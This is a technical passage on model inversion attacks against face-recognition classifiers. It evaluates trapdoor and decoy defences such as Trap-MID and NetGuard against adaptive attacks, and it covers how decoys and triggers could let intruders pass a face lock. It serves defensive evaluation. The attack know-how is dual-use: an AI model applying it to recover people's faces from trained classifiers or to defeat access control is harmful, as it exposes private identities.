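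The defender should decide what counts as success before scoring, as with the limits on accuracy. A reasonable rule is that every evaluator's score and the human identification rate must be clearly lower than for the undefended classifier, and the FaceNet distance must be higher. If only the standard evaluator's score falls, the defender should assume that the reconstructions still show the right people until a line-up suggests otherwise.

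## Attacking the defended classifier again

NetGuard trains a classifier to reject a fixed set of saved reconstructions, but an attacker who copies the finished model never uses those images. The attacker starts a new search on the new weights, and that search can end at any face the generator can produce, including a likeness of Anna that no shadow attack found.

Fine-tuning probably lowers confidence for many faces outside the saved set, because images with similar features depend on the same weights. To measure how far this effect extends, the company has to attack the fine-tuned classifier. It can't just score more reconstructions from the same shadow attack, even ones it held out of training, because those also come from a search on the old weights. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020), which concerns membership inference, gives the general rule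 that the attacker acts last and knows the defence. Under that rule, even a perfect result against an attack that wasn't adapted to the defence doesn't show that the defence works.

### The ideal defence as a min-max problem

Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of generator inputs whose faces people would recognise as Anna. An ideal defence would choose the classifier's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \Big[ L_{\text{genuine}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} P_\theta(\text{Anna} \mid G(w)) \Big]$$

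The inner maximum is the highest confidence that any likeness of Anna can get from a classifier with those weights. The defender wants weights that make this maximum small while the classifier still recognises genuine photographs, and $\gamma$ sets how much the first aim counts relative to the second. NetGuard replaces the maximum with an average over a hundred fixed faces. If all hundred score 0.05 and one unseen likeness scores 0.98, the average is 0.05 but the maximum is at least 0.98.

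The genuine loss limits how low the maximum can go. If the classifier labels a photograph "Anna" with a confidence of 0.80 and the generator can produce a near-copy of it, the near-copy will also score about 0.80 unless the classifier is very sensitive to tiny differences between images. A decoy that scores 0.97 would still mislead an attacker whose search always found the highest score, but not one who knew about the decoy and looked for other faces that score well.

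Adversarial training has the same mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the photograph $x$ that alters no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. At every training step, the defender searches for the change that does the most harm given the current weights and trains on the changed photograph, whereas NetGuard does not repeat this search as training proceeds.

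The inner search is also far easier in adversarial training. It starts from a known photograph, stays within a tiny distance of it, and takes 10 steps in the version Smith and colleagues use. GMI takes 1,500 steps from each starting point and can end at any face the generator produces. There is also no formula for $\mathcal{W}$, so somebody has to judge whether a face shows Anna, and automatic judges disagree.

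The two methods also have conflicting goals. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to keep the label "Anna" on a slightly altered photograph of her, while an inversion defence teaches it to withhold that label from a generated likeness. If the likeness is within $\epsilon$ of the photograph, no classifier can do both. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) proves that the early pixel-based inversion attack, with no penalty for unrealistic images, solves the same optimisation problem as a targeted adversarial attack with no limit on the size of the change. *Robust or Private?* (2019) found that ordinary adversarial training makes classifiers more vulnerable to inversion. A defender can therefore reuse the repeated inner search from adversarial training, but not its training goal.

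This has a precedent in membership inference. Abhyankar describes adversarial regularisation, in which a second model learns to carry out the attack while the classifier trains to defeat it. That attack only has to decide whether a record was in the training set, so repeating it throughout training is practical. Repeating a model inversion attack takes more computation because it has to search for a whole face each time.

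### What repeated shadow attacks could achieve

A company can approximate the min-max problem by running NetGuard in rounds:

1. Attack the current classifier from new random starts.
2. Pick out the reconstructions that still look like Anna.
3. Add them to the earlier ones and fine-tune on the whole collection, with the genuine loss and the decoys as before.
4. Repeat until a fresh attack no longer finds her.

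Each round would find likenesses that the previous one left exposed. The company should keep the old reconstructions, because otherwise the classifier could regain confidence in them while it learns to reject the new ones. Her likeness could also turn up under another name, so the company should attack Ben's and Carla's labels in every round too.

The attack takes a lot of computation, but perhaps not too much for one person. A hundred GMI reconstructions require about as much computation from the classifier as five passes through a private set of 30,000 images. Ten rounds would require as much as 50 passes, the number Liu and Chen use to train a complete classifier.

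If none of 100 fresh searches in the final round finds Anna, the company still can't rule out a 3% chance of success per search, because at that rate all 100 would fail about 5% of the time. An attacker who ran another 100 searches at that rate would have a 95% chance of finding her face at least once, but might not know which face was hers.

That calculation also assumes that the attacker runs the same attack as the company. Running more rounds with the same generator, loss and step size cannot show how the classifier responds to different ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of NetGuard over repeated rounds or against an attack adjusted to it. Trap-MID provides the best evidence on how well a misleading defence works when the attack changes.

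### Distilled copies get past the trapdoors

LOMMA came out a year before Trap-MID and was not designed to defeat it. Nguyen and colleagues added distilled copies of the target classifier, trained on public photographs, to filter out reconstructions that fit only the quirks of one network. A trapdoor is a deliberately planted quirk, and the copies largely fail to learn it because the public photographs contain no triggers.

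As an invented example, suppose the target gives a stranger's face with Anna's trigger a confidence of 0.97, while each of three copies gives it 0.001. The target gives a good likeness of Anna 0.84, and each copy gives it 0.30. On the target alone, the stranger's face has the lower loss, at 0.03 against 0.17. Averaged over all four networks, the loss is 5.19 for the stranger's face and 0.95 for the likeness, so the search now favours Anna's face.

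Liu and Chen ran LOMMA on top of two older attacks and on three networks. The table gives attack accuracy.

| Network | Older attack | Trap-MID, without LOMMA | Trap-MID, with LOMMA | No defence, with LOMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | GMI | 0.24% | 41.63% | 67.60% |
| VGG-16 | KED-MI | 9.24% | 61.25% | 79.47% |
| Face.evoLVe | GMI | 0.06% | 45.36% | 84.24% |
| Face.evoLVe | KED-MI | 0.42% | 62.24% | 89.82% |
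| ResNet-152 | GMI | 0.06% | 45.70% | 83.02% |
| ResNet-152 | KED-MI | 0.58% | 69.86% | 90.22% |

On ResNet-152, Trap-MID stops KED-MI almost completely, but KED-MI with LOMMA succeeds more than two thirds of the time. Trap-MID still lowers the success rate of attacks with LOMMA by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on the row. On VGG-16, however, KED-MI with LOMMA succeeds 61.25% of the time against Trap-MID and 63.56% against BiDO, and these rates are hardly distinguishable given how much both vary between seeds. Against the worst Trap-MID classifier in that test, the attack succeeded 69.32% of the time.

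The triggers still had some effect. Liu and Chen paired reconstructions from the KED-MI version with genuine photographs, and their trigger detector scored the reconstruction higher in about 83% of pairs. Many reconstructions therefore seem to contain both traces of a trigger and a likeness of the right person.

NetGuard's decoys might survive distillation better, but only if the attacker's public photographs include people who look like Dora. The target would label those people "Anna", and the copies would learn the same mistake. This is only a prediction.

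### An attacker who knows about the trapdoors

Liu and Chen also adapted the PLG-MI attack to counter their defence. The stronger version, PLG-MI++, assumes that the attacker has the trapdoor signatures, which are the average internal features that each trigger produces. It steers reconstructions away from those signatures and towards the features of public photographs that the classifier associates with the chosen label. The weaker version, PLG-MI+, uses only the public photographs. It assumes an attacker who knows that trapdoors exist but not what they look like.

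| Public photographs | Attack | Attack accuracy, Trap-MID | Attack accuracy, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | PLG-MI | 6.23% | 95.81% |
| CelebA | PLG-MI+ | 74.26% | 98.78% |
| CelebA | PLG-MI++ | 70.44% | – |
| FFHQ | PLG-MI | 0.86% | 89.22% |
| FFHQ | PLG-MI+ | 21.85% | 89.36% |
| FFHQ | PLG-MI++ | 31.03% | – |

Attack accuracy rises from 6% to more than 70% with public photographs from the same source as the private ones. Knowing the signatures adds nothing in this case, so keeping the triggers secret does not protect against this attacker. With FFHQ, a different set of portraits, knowing the signatures raises accuracy by about nine points, so a company should still delete its triggers after training.

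Changing the public data makes a bigger difference than the signatures do. Trap-MID's best remaining advantage over no defence is about 25 points with CelebA and 58 with FFHQ. Liu and Chen explain that when the public faces are less like the private ones, the private faces are harder to reach and the trapdoors become the easier target. But the defender doesn't choose the attacker's photographs, and anyone who knows roughly what pictures a company's door camera takes can collect ones that resemble them more closely than FFHQ does.

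The results also vary a lot between classifiers. Under PLG-MI++ with CelebA, the nearest-neighbour distance had a standard deviation of 382 across seeds, compared with 148 under the ordinary attack. Some of the five classifiers probably resisted the attack much better than average, and others worse.

### Changing only the loss and the step size

Smith and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed with much less effort than PLG-MI++, which requires somebody to study the defence and design an attack around it. They changed only the loss and step size of PPA, the standard attack for high-resolution faces, and kept the same generator and classifiers. They ran the standard attack and two altered versions against classifiers from 13 training conditions, including nine published methods, an undefended baseline and ordinary adversarial training.

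On ResNet-152, at least one altered version of the attack beat the standard one in 25 of 26 comparisons. The exception was a classifier deliberately trained to be fragile. The table shows a selection of the results, with the strongest of the three attacks for each classifier. MixUp, which trains on blends of two photographs and their labels, is a common way to improve accuracy and was not intended as a privacy defence.

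| Training | FaceScrub, standard attack | FaceScrub, strongest | CelebA, standard attack | CelebA, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| Negative smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| Random erasing | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |

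Smith and colleagues point out that a classifier defended with Trap-MID leaks more under the altered attack (87.3%) than an undefended classifier does under the standard one (82.3%). This doesn't mean that Trap-MID makes matters worse, because the altered attack also recovers more from the undefended classifier. A fair comparison uses the strongest attack on both. The next table shows how much each method still reduces attack accuracy in that comparison and how much it lowers test accuracy, in percentage points.

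| Defence | FaceScrub, reduction in leakage | FaceScrub, accuracy lost | CelebA, reduction in leakage | CelebA, accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap-MID | 9.6 | 1.7 | 39.3 | 3.9 |
| Negative smoothing | 27.7 | 3.2 | 33.6 | 4.0 |
| TL-DMI | 51.0 | 5.2 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Random erasing | 26.5 | 0.2 | 43.7 | 8.9 |
| MID | 37.9 | −0.7 | −8.6 | 4.3 |
| BiDO | 9.3 | 2.3 | 17.4 | 9.8 |

On FaceScrub, Trap-MID seemed to reduce leakage by 42 points under the standard attack, but the reduction is only 9.6 points when the classifier is attacked again. On CelebA, the leakage gap between the defended and undefended classifiers is about as wide as before, although Trap-MID now removes 57% of the leakage instead of 80%. Smith and colleagues used the more private of the two available Trap-MID settings on each dataset, so a careless choice of blend ratio doesn't explain the FaceScrub result.

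No method does best on both datasets. MID looks excellent on FaceScrub, where it also improves the classifier's accuracy, but on CelebA it is worse than no defence. Each figure comes from a single trained classifier and attacks on 100 identities. If all of a person's reconstructions succeed or fail together, the standard error of Trap-MID's 9.6 points is nearly four points, not counting variation between seeds.

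On a second network, DenseNet-169, the protection was similar but test accuracy fell further. Trap-MID's remaining reduction was 13.5 points on FaceScrub and 40.1 on CelebA, but Trap-MID lowered test accuracy on CelebA by 14.5 points.

Smith and colleagues made the same changes to IF-GMI, the extension of PPA, but they mostly didn't help. Unaltered IF-GMI scored 97.6% against the undefended FaceScrub classifier and 63.3% against Trap-MID, so the defense had an apparent benefit of 34 points. But the altered PPA had reached 87.3% against the same defended classifier. Comparing the strongest attack on each classifier brings the benefit back to about 10 points.

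The 13 conditions did not include NetGuard or Data-Centric Defense. Gong et al. and Chen et al. report strong protection, but the evidence for both methods comes from published attacks that nobody had adapted to them. Data-Centric Defense is meant to work partly by making the loss steep around the protected person's face, so a fair test would have to include both smaller and larger steps.

### Attacks that see only labels

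An attacker who sees only the top label has no gradient to follow, so the loss and step-size changes above don't apply directly. The published results for this setting all use BREP-MI. Liu and Chen attacked 300 CelebA identities on VGG-16, as did Ho and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack accuracy, Liu and Chen | Attack accuracy, Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.00% | 69.67% |
| MID | 46.33% | – |
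| BiDO | 39.00% | 39.73% |
| Negative smoothing | 52.00% | – |
| TL-DMI | – | 42.00% |
| Trap-MID | 0.00% | – |

Data-Centric Defense also brought BREP-MI down to 0% in Abhyankar's tests. The misleading defences therefore do much better against this attack than the other defences. No results are available for NetGuard against label-only attacks.

These zeros may not hold against a different label-only attack. The knowledge-transfer attack trains a substitute classifier on the target's labels, which *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes as turning a label-only attack into a white-box one. Ordinary artificial faces rarely contain a trigger, so the substitute could fail to learn the trapdoors, as LOMMA's copies do. Nobody appears to have tried this attack on Trap-MID.

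### A test procedure

A defender can test a finished classifier as follows, scoring the reconstructions with several evaluators and human checks as before:

1. Train an undefended control on the same photographs, and make sure that it is a good classifier. *Rank Matters* warns that recent defence papers test on relatively inaccurate models, and finds that existing defences almost completely fail against advanced attacks once test accuracy on FaceScrub passes 96%.
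2. Freeze both classifiers. Give the attacker the weights and a full description of the defence. Secrets such as triggers or the decoy's identity belong in a separate run, which shows how much the defence depends on them.
3. Run several published attacks on both classifiers, with public photographs that closely match the private ones and with others that don't.
4. Tune every attack separately for each classifier, with the same computing budget. Vary the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of starts, in combination as well as one at a time. Tune on some identities and report results on others.
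5. Add attacks that rely less on the defended classifier's own slopes, including distilled copies and at least two label-only attacks.
6. Design one attack specifically against the defence. For NetGuard, it should ignore faces that resemble the decoy.
7. Repeat with several random seeds, and report the strongest attack on each classifier.
8. Report the people with the highest leakage separately.

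The fourth step tests changes to the attack in combination because earlier tests did not. Struppek and colleagues tried a different loss and a higher step size separately against negative smoothing, so they did not find the weakness that Smith and colleagues later reported. Altered attacks aren't always stronger than the standard one. One scored 57.5% against BiDO on FaceScrub, where the standard attack scored 75.4%.

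An attack designed around a defence can also be weaker than a generic one. When Tran and colleagues tested random erasing, taking the erased regions into account didn't help the attacker, but changing the loss and step size raised leakage from 45.6% to 70.4%.

The last step follows *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), which examined five defences against membership inference. Averages over the whole training set hid the records at greatest risk. None of the five defences gave effective protection against attacks adapted to each defence and aimed at those records. In a face classifier, people with unusual features or many training photographs might be most at risk, and a company would want to know who they are.

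### When a failed attack looks like privacy

A low attack score can mean that the classifier reveals little or that the attack's search failed. With a misleading defence, the search should end at a decoy to which the classifier gives high confidence. If the final confidence is low, the attack has reached neither the decoy nor the person, and a better search might reach either.

Large swings in accuracy between attack settings are another warning that a low score may come from a weak attack. On FaceScrub, attack accuracy against the same classifier, defended with negative smoothing, was 10.5%, 46.7% or 69.2%, depending only on the attack's loss and step size. The lowest figure therefore reflected poorly chosen attack settings. Scores that keep rising with more steps or more starts point to the same problem.

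Testing an attack on the undefended control and on classifiers trained with ordinary methods can also show that the attack is weak. Under standard PPA, MixUp seemed to cut leakage on FaceScrub from 82.3% to 48.8%, which would have made it nearly as protective as Trap-MID. But MixUp's leakage was 90.6% under the strongest attack.

It is also a warning sign when an attack with less access does relatively well. In Liu and Chen's tests on VGG-16, negative smoothing cut KED-MI's accuracy by 43% but BREP-MI's by only 20%, although BREP-MI has access only to labels. This suggests that part of the protection came from distorting the gradients that KED-MI follows. The evidence is only moderate, because BREP-MI was tested on the 300 identities for which it had found a starting face.

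The slopes can be informative even when the standard attack usually fails. Smith and colleagues plotted which pixels that attack would change. For the classifier with negative smoothing, the pattern clearly traced the eyes, nose and mouth, although the attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time. However, the lack of a face in the pattern doesn't show that a classifier is safe. Trap-MID's slopes looked sparse and much less like a face, and only about 1% of their length lay in directions that the generator could follow, compared with 14% for the undefended classifier, yet the altered attack still succeeded 87.3% of the time.

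The defender can also run a check that no outsider can, because the defender has Anna's photographs. The defender finds a generator input that already produces a good likeness of her and starts the search there. If the search stays at her face with high confidence, the classifier still accepts her likeness, and the defence only makes it harder to find. If the search moves to the decoy from many such starting points, and under several losses and step sizes, that is much better evidence that the defence misleads attackers as intended.

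## Costs that test accuracy does not show

Ordinary test sets contain no photographs of strangers who resemble a decoy and no images altered to fool the classifier, so a defence can keep its test accuracy and still make the classifier easier to deceive.

### When a decoy opens the door

Liu and Chen say that a NetGuard classifier might accept an unrelated person as the protected one, but they do not measure how often this happens. NetGuard's decoys come from a generator, so a real photograph of Dora may score lower than the decoys do. Data-Centric Defense instead trains on real photographs of Dora under Anna's name, so its classifier should accept her as Anna almost every time.

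Raising the lock's threshold doesn't help. In the invented figures for NetGuard, a genuine photograph of Anna scores 0.80 after fine-tuning and a decoy scores 0.97. Raising the threshold from 0.75, which admits both, to 0.90 would shut out Anna's photograph and still admit the decoy. Checking that a live person is at the camera stops a printed portrait, but it doesn't stop Dora, because she is a live person.

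The inversion attack also produces a face like Dora's, and since she comes from a public dataset of well-known people, an image search may well find her name. The attacker would then know whose face opens Anna's door, though not what Anna looks like. Dora never agreed to be a decoy, so an artificial face would be fairer, although it might happen to resemble a real person.

How much this matters depends on what the classifier is for. If a program that sorts holiday pictures puts Dora in Anna's album, the user can move the picture, and nobody gains from the mistake. If the classifier controls a door, one false acceptance lets an intruder in, and intruders have a reason to look for such errors. A company that uses decoys in access control should also require a badge or a PIN.

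The company should measure false accepts for Dora, her lookalikes and strangers at the threshold that opens the lock, since counting top labels is a poor measure of who gets in. It should also run the same photographs through an undefended control. Measuring the rate for ordinary strangers takes a very large sample. If a lock accepts none of $n$ strangers, its true false accept rate could still be about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Even if the lock rejected all 9,131 people in VGGFace2, that would only show that the rate is below about 1 in 3,000. Extra photographs of the same people add little, because a classifier that rejects somebody once will usually do so again.

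### A trigger works as a key

Trap-MID gives the classifier a trigger pattern for each identity, so a classifier with 1,000 identities has 1,000 triggers. Liu and Chen configured theirs so that a trigger works more than 99% of the time. Anyone who has a person's trigger can make nearly any face pass as that person's.

Deleting the triggers after training helps, but an attacker who has the model's weights can search for them. Most of the reconstructions that inversion attacks made from Trap-MID showed signs of a trigger, so an image that fails to reveal a person's face may still let an attacker pass as that person. An attacker can also fool an undefended classifier, but normally has to compute a new change for each photograph, whereas the same trigger works on all of them.

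The intruder also has to get the altered image into the classifier. This is easy if a web service accepts uploads. At a door, the camera would have to pick up the faint pattern, and Liu and Chen tested only digital images. But the crops and rotations in Trap-MID's training, which make the defence more reliable, also make the pattern easier to use as a key.

A defender can measure how often each trigger lets strangers through by blending it into their photographs and counting how many the system accepts. If the system has a camera, the defender should repeat the test through the camera.

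### Trapdoors as an alarm

Defenders of trapdoors can reasonably reply that a trapdoor can also catch intruders. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) introduced this idea to detect adversarial examples, such as a photograph of an intruder with small changes that make the classifier label it "Anna". The search for those changes tends to find the trapdoor because it is the easiest way to get that label. The altered photograph then produces internal features like those of a photograph containing the trigger, so the system can raise an alarm.

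Liu and Chen tested on Trap-MID whether the signature detector they had used on reconstructions could also catch adversarial examples. They again set it to wrongly flag 5% of genuine photographs. It caught more than 78% of the adversarial examples made by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, both when the attacks could change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels and when the limit applied to the size of the change over the whole image.

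An ordinary classifier doesn't offer this benefit, but the detector would be impractical as a door alarm. If 1,000 employees each come in four times a day, a 5% false positive rate means 200 false alarms a day. An intruder who makes five attempts, each with a 22% chance of going unnoticed, has a 71% chance of getting at least one past the detector if the attempts are independent.

The detector also does much worse against an attacker who knows about it. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reduced the detection rate of the baseline version of Shan and colleagues' defence to 0% without making larger changes to the images. The area under the detection curve fell to 0.02, where 0.5 is random guessing, so the detector nearly always rated genuine images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness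 and checking more of the network's layers. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reports that a new attack got past the honeypot defence again, and the defence's designers confirmed it.

Liu and Chen describe a detector without the added randomness or layers. They did not test it against attackers who try to avoid it, so the 78% is best read as a detection rate for attackers who do not suspect a detector is there.

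The detector also conflicts with the privacy defence, because it has to store the trapdoor signatures that the adaptive attack PLG-MI++ needs. A company that runs the detector should therefore keep the signatures on a server rather than in the lock.

### Leakage and robust accuracy

Trapdoor defences deliberately make a classifier react to triggers, which are changes that people can't see. In July 2026, Torp, Smith and Breuer found that several defences without trapdoors also make classifiers more sensitive to such changes (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*).

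Robust accuracy is the share of photographs that a classifier still labels correctly after AutoAttack alters them to cause errors, changing no pixel by more than $\epsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1. At $\epsilon = 0.031$, or eight brightness levels, nearly every classifier scored zero, with or without a defence, so the comparison used much smaller limits of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. At 0.0005, an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub had a robust accuracy of 89.9%. TL-DMI, a defence that freezes the early layers, had cut the accuracy of the PPA inversion attack from 88.2% to 19.0%, but the classifier it defended had a robust accuracy of zero.

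Their explanation is that the classifier relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to classify genuine photographs but are invisible to people and easily destroyed by small changes. Suppose Anna's logit is $v + 300f$, where $v$ measures the shape of her jaw and $f$ a faint pattern in the pixels. If her photographs have $v = 1$ and $f = 0.01$, the jaw contributes 1 to the logit and the pattern contributes 3. An inversion attack can get most of a high score by reproducing the pattern, and may return the wrong jaw. But the same reliance on $f$ makes the classifier fragile, because lowering $f$ by just 0.02 takes 6 off the logit, which could easily change the label.

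To test the relation, Torp and colleagues fitted this equation to 18 classifiers, some undefended and the rest trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI:

$$\text{leakage} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{\text{test}} + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001}$$

Leakage is PPA's attack accuracy, $A_{\text{test}}$ is test accuracy, and the other terms are robust accuracy at each $\epsilon$. The linear model had an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. A version that keeps predicted leakage between 0 and 1 reached a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.95. This is a very close fit, although a model with five coefficients can easily overfit data from only 18 classifiers.

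From the second model, they calculate how much robust accuracy is lost for each percentage point of reduced leakage: 0.31 points at $\epsilon = 0.0025$, 5.4 at 0.0005 and 0.91 at 0.00001. These figures depend on the predicted leakage $\mu$, because the model's slope is $\beta\mu(1-\mu)$. With $\beta = 12.83$ and $\mu = 0.5$, one more point of robust accuracy goes with 3.2 more points of leakage, and the reciprocal of 3.2 is 0.31. At a leakage of 10%, the same calculation gives 0.87. The 5.4 is large because its coefficient is small, which means that robust accuracy at 0.0005 adds little to the prediction once the other values are included. Its confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 58.3, so it is a poor estimate of the accuracy lost.

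The fall from 90% to zero also matters less in practice than it seems to. A change of 0.0025 is about two thirds of one brightness level, and ordinary image files can't store changes that small. An attacker who has the weights and can change pixels by up to eight levels already defeats the undefended classifier every time. The loss matters more to an owner who would otherwise have used adversarial training, because that owner gives up real protection. Low robust accuracy also doesn't show that the lock will fail in poor light, because AutoAttack searches for the worst possible change, while poor light isn't chosen to fool the classifier. The owner should test compression, blur and lighting separately.

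### Training a classifier to be fragile

A close fit across 18 classifiers can't show that fragility causes privacy. Torp and colleagues therefore designed a training method that makes a classifier fragile on purpose, which they call anti-adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\text{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \lambda \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y'\big)\Big], \qquad y' \neq y$$

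For each photograph, the procedure is:

1. Draw a wrong label at random, say "Anna" for a photograph of Ben.
2. Search for a tiny change $\delta$ that moves the classifier towards "Anna".
3. Train on the original photograph as "Ben" and, with weight $\lambda$, on the altered one as "Anna".

This method labels the altered photograph "Anna", so the classifier learns to treat the change as a sign of Anna. Ordinary adversarial training would label it "Ben", which teaches the classifier to ignore the change. The first term of the loss keeps the classifier accurate on unaltered photographs. For ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, $\lambda$ was 0.04, the search took three steps, and no pixel could change by more than 0.00015, or about a twenty-fifth of a brightness level.

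Trap-MID's loss has almost the same form. Trap-MID also trains on a slightly altered photograph of Ben with the label "Anna", but it uses one stored pattern per label instead of searching for a new one for each photograph. A trapdoor is in effect a non-robust feature the defender has planted, so Trap-MID's low robust accuracy is unsurprising.

Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 classifiers on FaceScrub and randomly chose five to receive the extra term. PPA's attack accuracy was 84% against the classifiers without the term and 6.5% against those with it. Their main classifier with the term had a test accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 95.8% for an undefended one. But at $\epsilon = 0.00001$, its robust accuracy was 11.9%, compared with 96.0% for the undefended classifier.

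They present $\lambda$ as a way to tune the trade-off, but in their tests it behaved more like a switch. Attack accuracy was already down to 9.9% at $\lambda = 0.01$. It reached its lowest value, 4.9%, at 0.06 and had risen to 7.1% by 0.15, where test accuracy was below 90%. Training also became unstable in later epochs, so they saved the model whenever its validation accuracy was within a chosen range.

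The random assignment makes this good evidence that the extra term causes the drop in attack accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about why, since the term also changes the gradients that the attack follows. Only about 2% of the length of those gradients lay in directions the generator could produce. Trap-MID's share was even lower, yet PPA still recovered most of its faces when run with a different loss and step size. Against the anti-adversarial classifier on FaceScrub, this altered version of PPA did no better than the standard one, which reached 5.8%. That makes it less likely that the attack is simply failing in its search, but neither paper tests this with distilled copies, which might learn visible features instead of the faint ones.

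By October, the same three researchers were describing anti-adversarial training as a tool for showing the trade-off, not as a practical defence. It surely isn't a practical defence for a door lock, because it teaches the classifier to accept anyone as Anna after an invisible change.

### The dispute over stored information

MID, BiDO and TL-DMI are based on a different idea, that a classifier leaks less when it stores less about its training photographs. Torp and colleagues argue that this isn't why such defences work, and offer three experiments as evidence.

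HSIC, the measure of statistical dependence that BiDO penalises, was about 72 at all four points measured in an undefended ResNet-152. It was about the same under TL-DMI, which leaked far less, and slightly higher under standard BiDO. Changing BiDO's weights reduced HSIC to between 1 and 9 at the first three points, but PPA still succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 78.0% against standard BiDO. This undermines the explanation that BiDO protects against inversion by reducing dependence. However, HSIC was still 72 at the fourth point, the one closest to the output, so the features that decide the label depended on the image as much as before.

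**Memorised photographs.** In one experiment, researchers shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so that a network could learn them only by memorising each photograph. The network gave 99.6% of the training photographs their shuffled labels, but labelled only 0.1% of the test photographs correctly. PPA's reconstructions were much further from the real faces, with a FaceNet distance of 1.25 instead of 0.77. This shows that memorising photographs isn't enough for model inversion to work. But after shuffling, each label covers a random mixture of people, so the attack has no single face to find. The result doesn't show that the memorised photographs are safe from other attacks.

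In one experiment, the same 97.8% of pixels were removed from every photograph before training. The network reached a test accuracy of 91.0%, and PPA succeeded 59.2% of the time. Against an undefended network whose training was stopped early, at a similar test accuracy of 91.7%, PPA succeeded 63.4% of the time. Removing nearly all the pixels therefore gave almost no more privacy than stopping early. The result also undermines some mathematical guarantees of unlimited protection for pixels the network never saw. These guarantees assume that the attacker has no outside knowledge of faces, but the attacker's generator supplies it.

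Still, a network can learn a great deal about a face from 2.2% of an image's pixels. In an image 224 pixels square, that is about 1,100 pixels, as many as in a thumbnail 33 pixels square. The researchers chose these pixels because they were useful for recognising people, and neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

The experiments show that the usual measures of stored information predict leakage poorly. They don't show that information is irrelevant, since a classifier that gave every image the same output would reveal nobody's face. The two accounts may also be compatible, since Torp and colleagues accept that the private information TL-DMI's designers describe could consist of non-robust features.

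### Does the relation hold for other defences?

In July, Torp and colleagues limited their claim to MID, BiDO and TL-DMI. They expected it to fail for defences that disrupt the attacker's gradients, such as negative smoothing and Trap-MID, and it did fail under standard attacks. Smith and colleagues revisited those exceptions in October 2026. They fitted the model to 16 classifiers that were either undefended or trained with the original three methods, then used it to predict leakage for 32 others, including some trained with Trap-MID, negative smoothing, random erasing, MixUp and adversarial training.

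| How they measured leakage | Pseudo-$R^2$, 32 held-out classifiers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, standard evaluator | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Strongest attack, standard evaluator | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Standard attack, robust evaluator | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Strongest attack, robust evaluator | 0.740 | 16 points |

The prediction improves as the attack and the evaluator get better, which suggests that some of the exceptions came from weak measurement. Predicting leakage for methods left out of the fit is also a harder test than July's. But an error of 16 points is large. If the model predicts 40% leakage, the true figure could easily be 25% or 55%.

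The coefficients also changed a great deal. For the same kind of attack and evaluator, the coefficient for robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.0025$ fell from 12.8 in July to 3.4 in October. At the October value, gaining one point of privacy would mean losing about 1.2 points of robust accuracy instead of 0.31. The coefficient at $\epsilon = 0.00001$ went from positive to negative. Robustness may therefore help to predict leakage, but these models can't reliably estimate how much robust accuracy is lost for each point of privacy gained.

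Some methods also depart from the pattern. The next table shows ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, each attacked with whichever of the three PPA variants was strongest against it.

| Training | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.0025$ | Robust accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.0005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.9% | 5.4% | 85.3% |
| Trap-MID | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TL-DMI | 45.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
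| Negative smoothing | 69.2% | 6.8% | 78.4% |
| Random erasing | 70.4% | 3.9% | 85.0% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 84.2% | 89.1% | 92.0% |

Trap-MID and TL-DMI have the same robust accuracy in both columns, but Trap-MID leaks almost twice as much. Trap-MID gains only about ten points of privacy for the same loss of robustness, so being less robust doesn't guarantee that a model is protected.

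Smith and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for the overall relation. The slopes of a robust classifier tend to point towards visible changes that a generator can make, such as a wider nose, while those of a fragile classifier point largely towards patterns it can't produce. But when they used the match between slopes and generator to predict leakage directly, the pseudo-$R^2$ on the held-out classifiers was only 0.085. They note that this match depends on the attack, whereas robust accuracy doesn't.

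A correlation also doesn't show whether a defence has to give up robustness to gain privacy. Freezing layers, for instance, could affect both for separate reasons. The randomised experiment shows that one way of making a classifier fragile also makes it private, but not that this is the only way to make it private. Neither regression includes NetGuard or Data-Centric Defense. Data-Centric Defense probably reduces robustness, since it gives wrong labels to faintly noisy copies of Anna's photographs.

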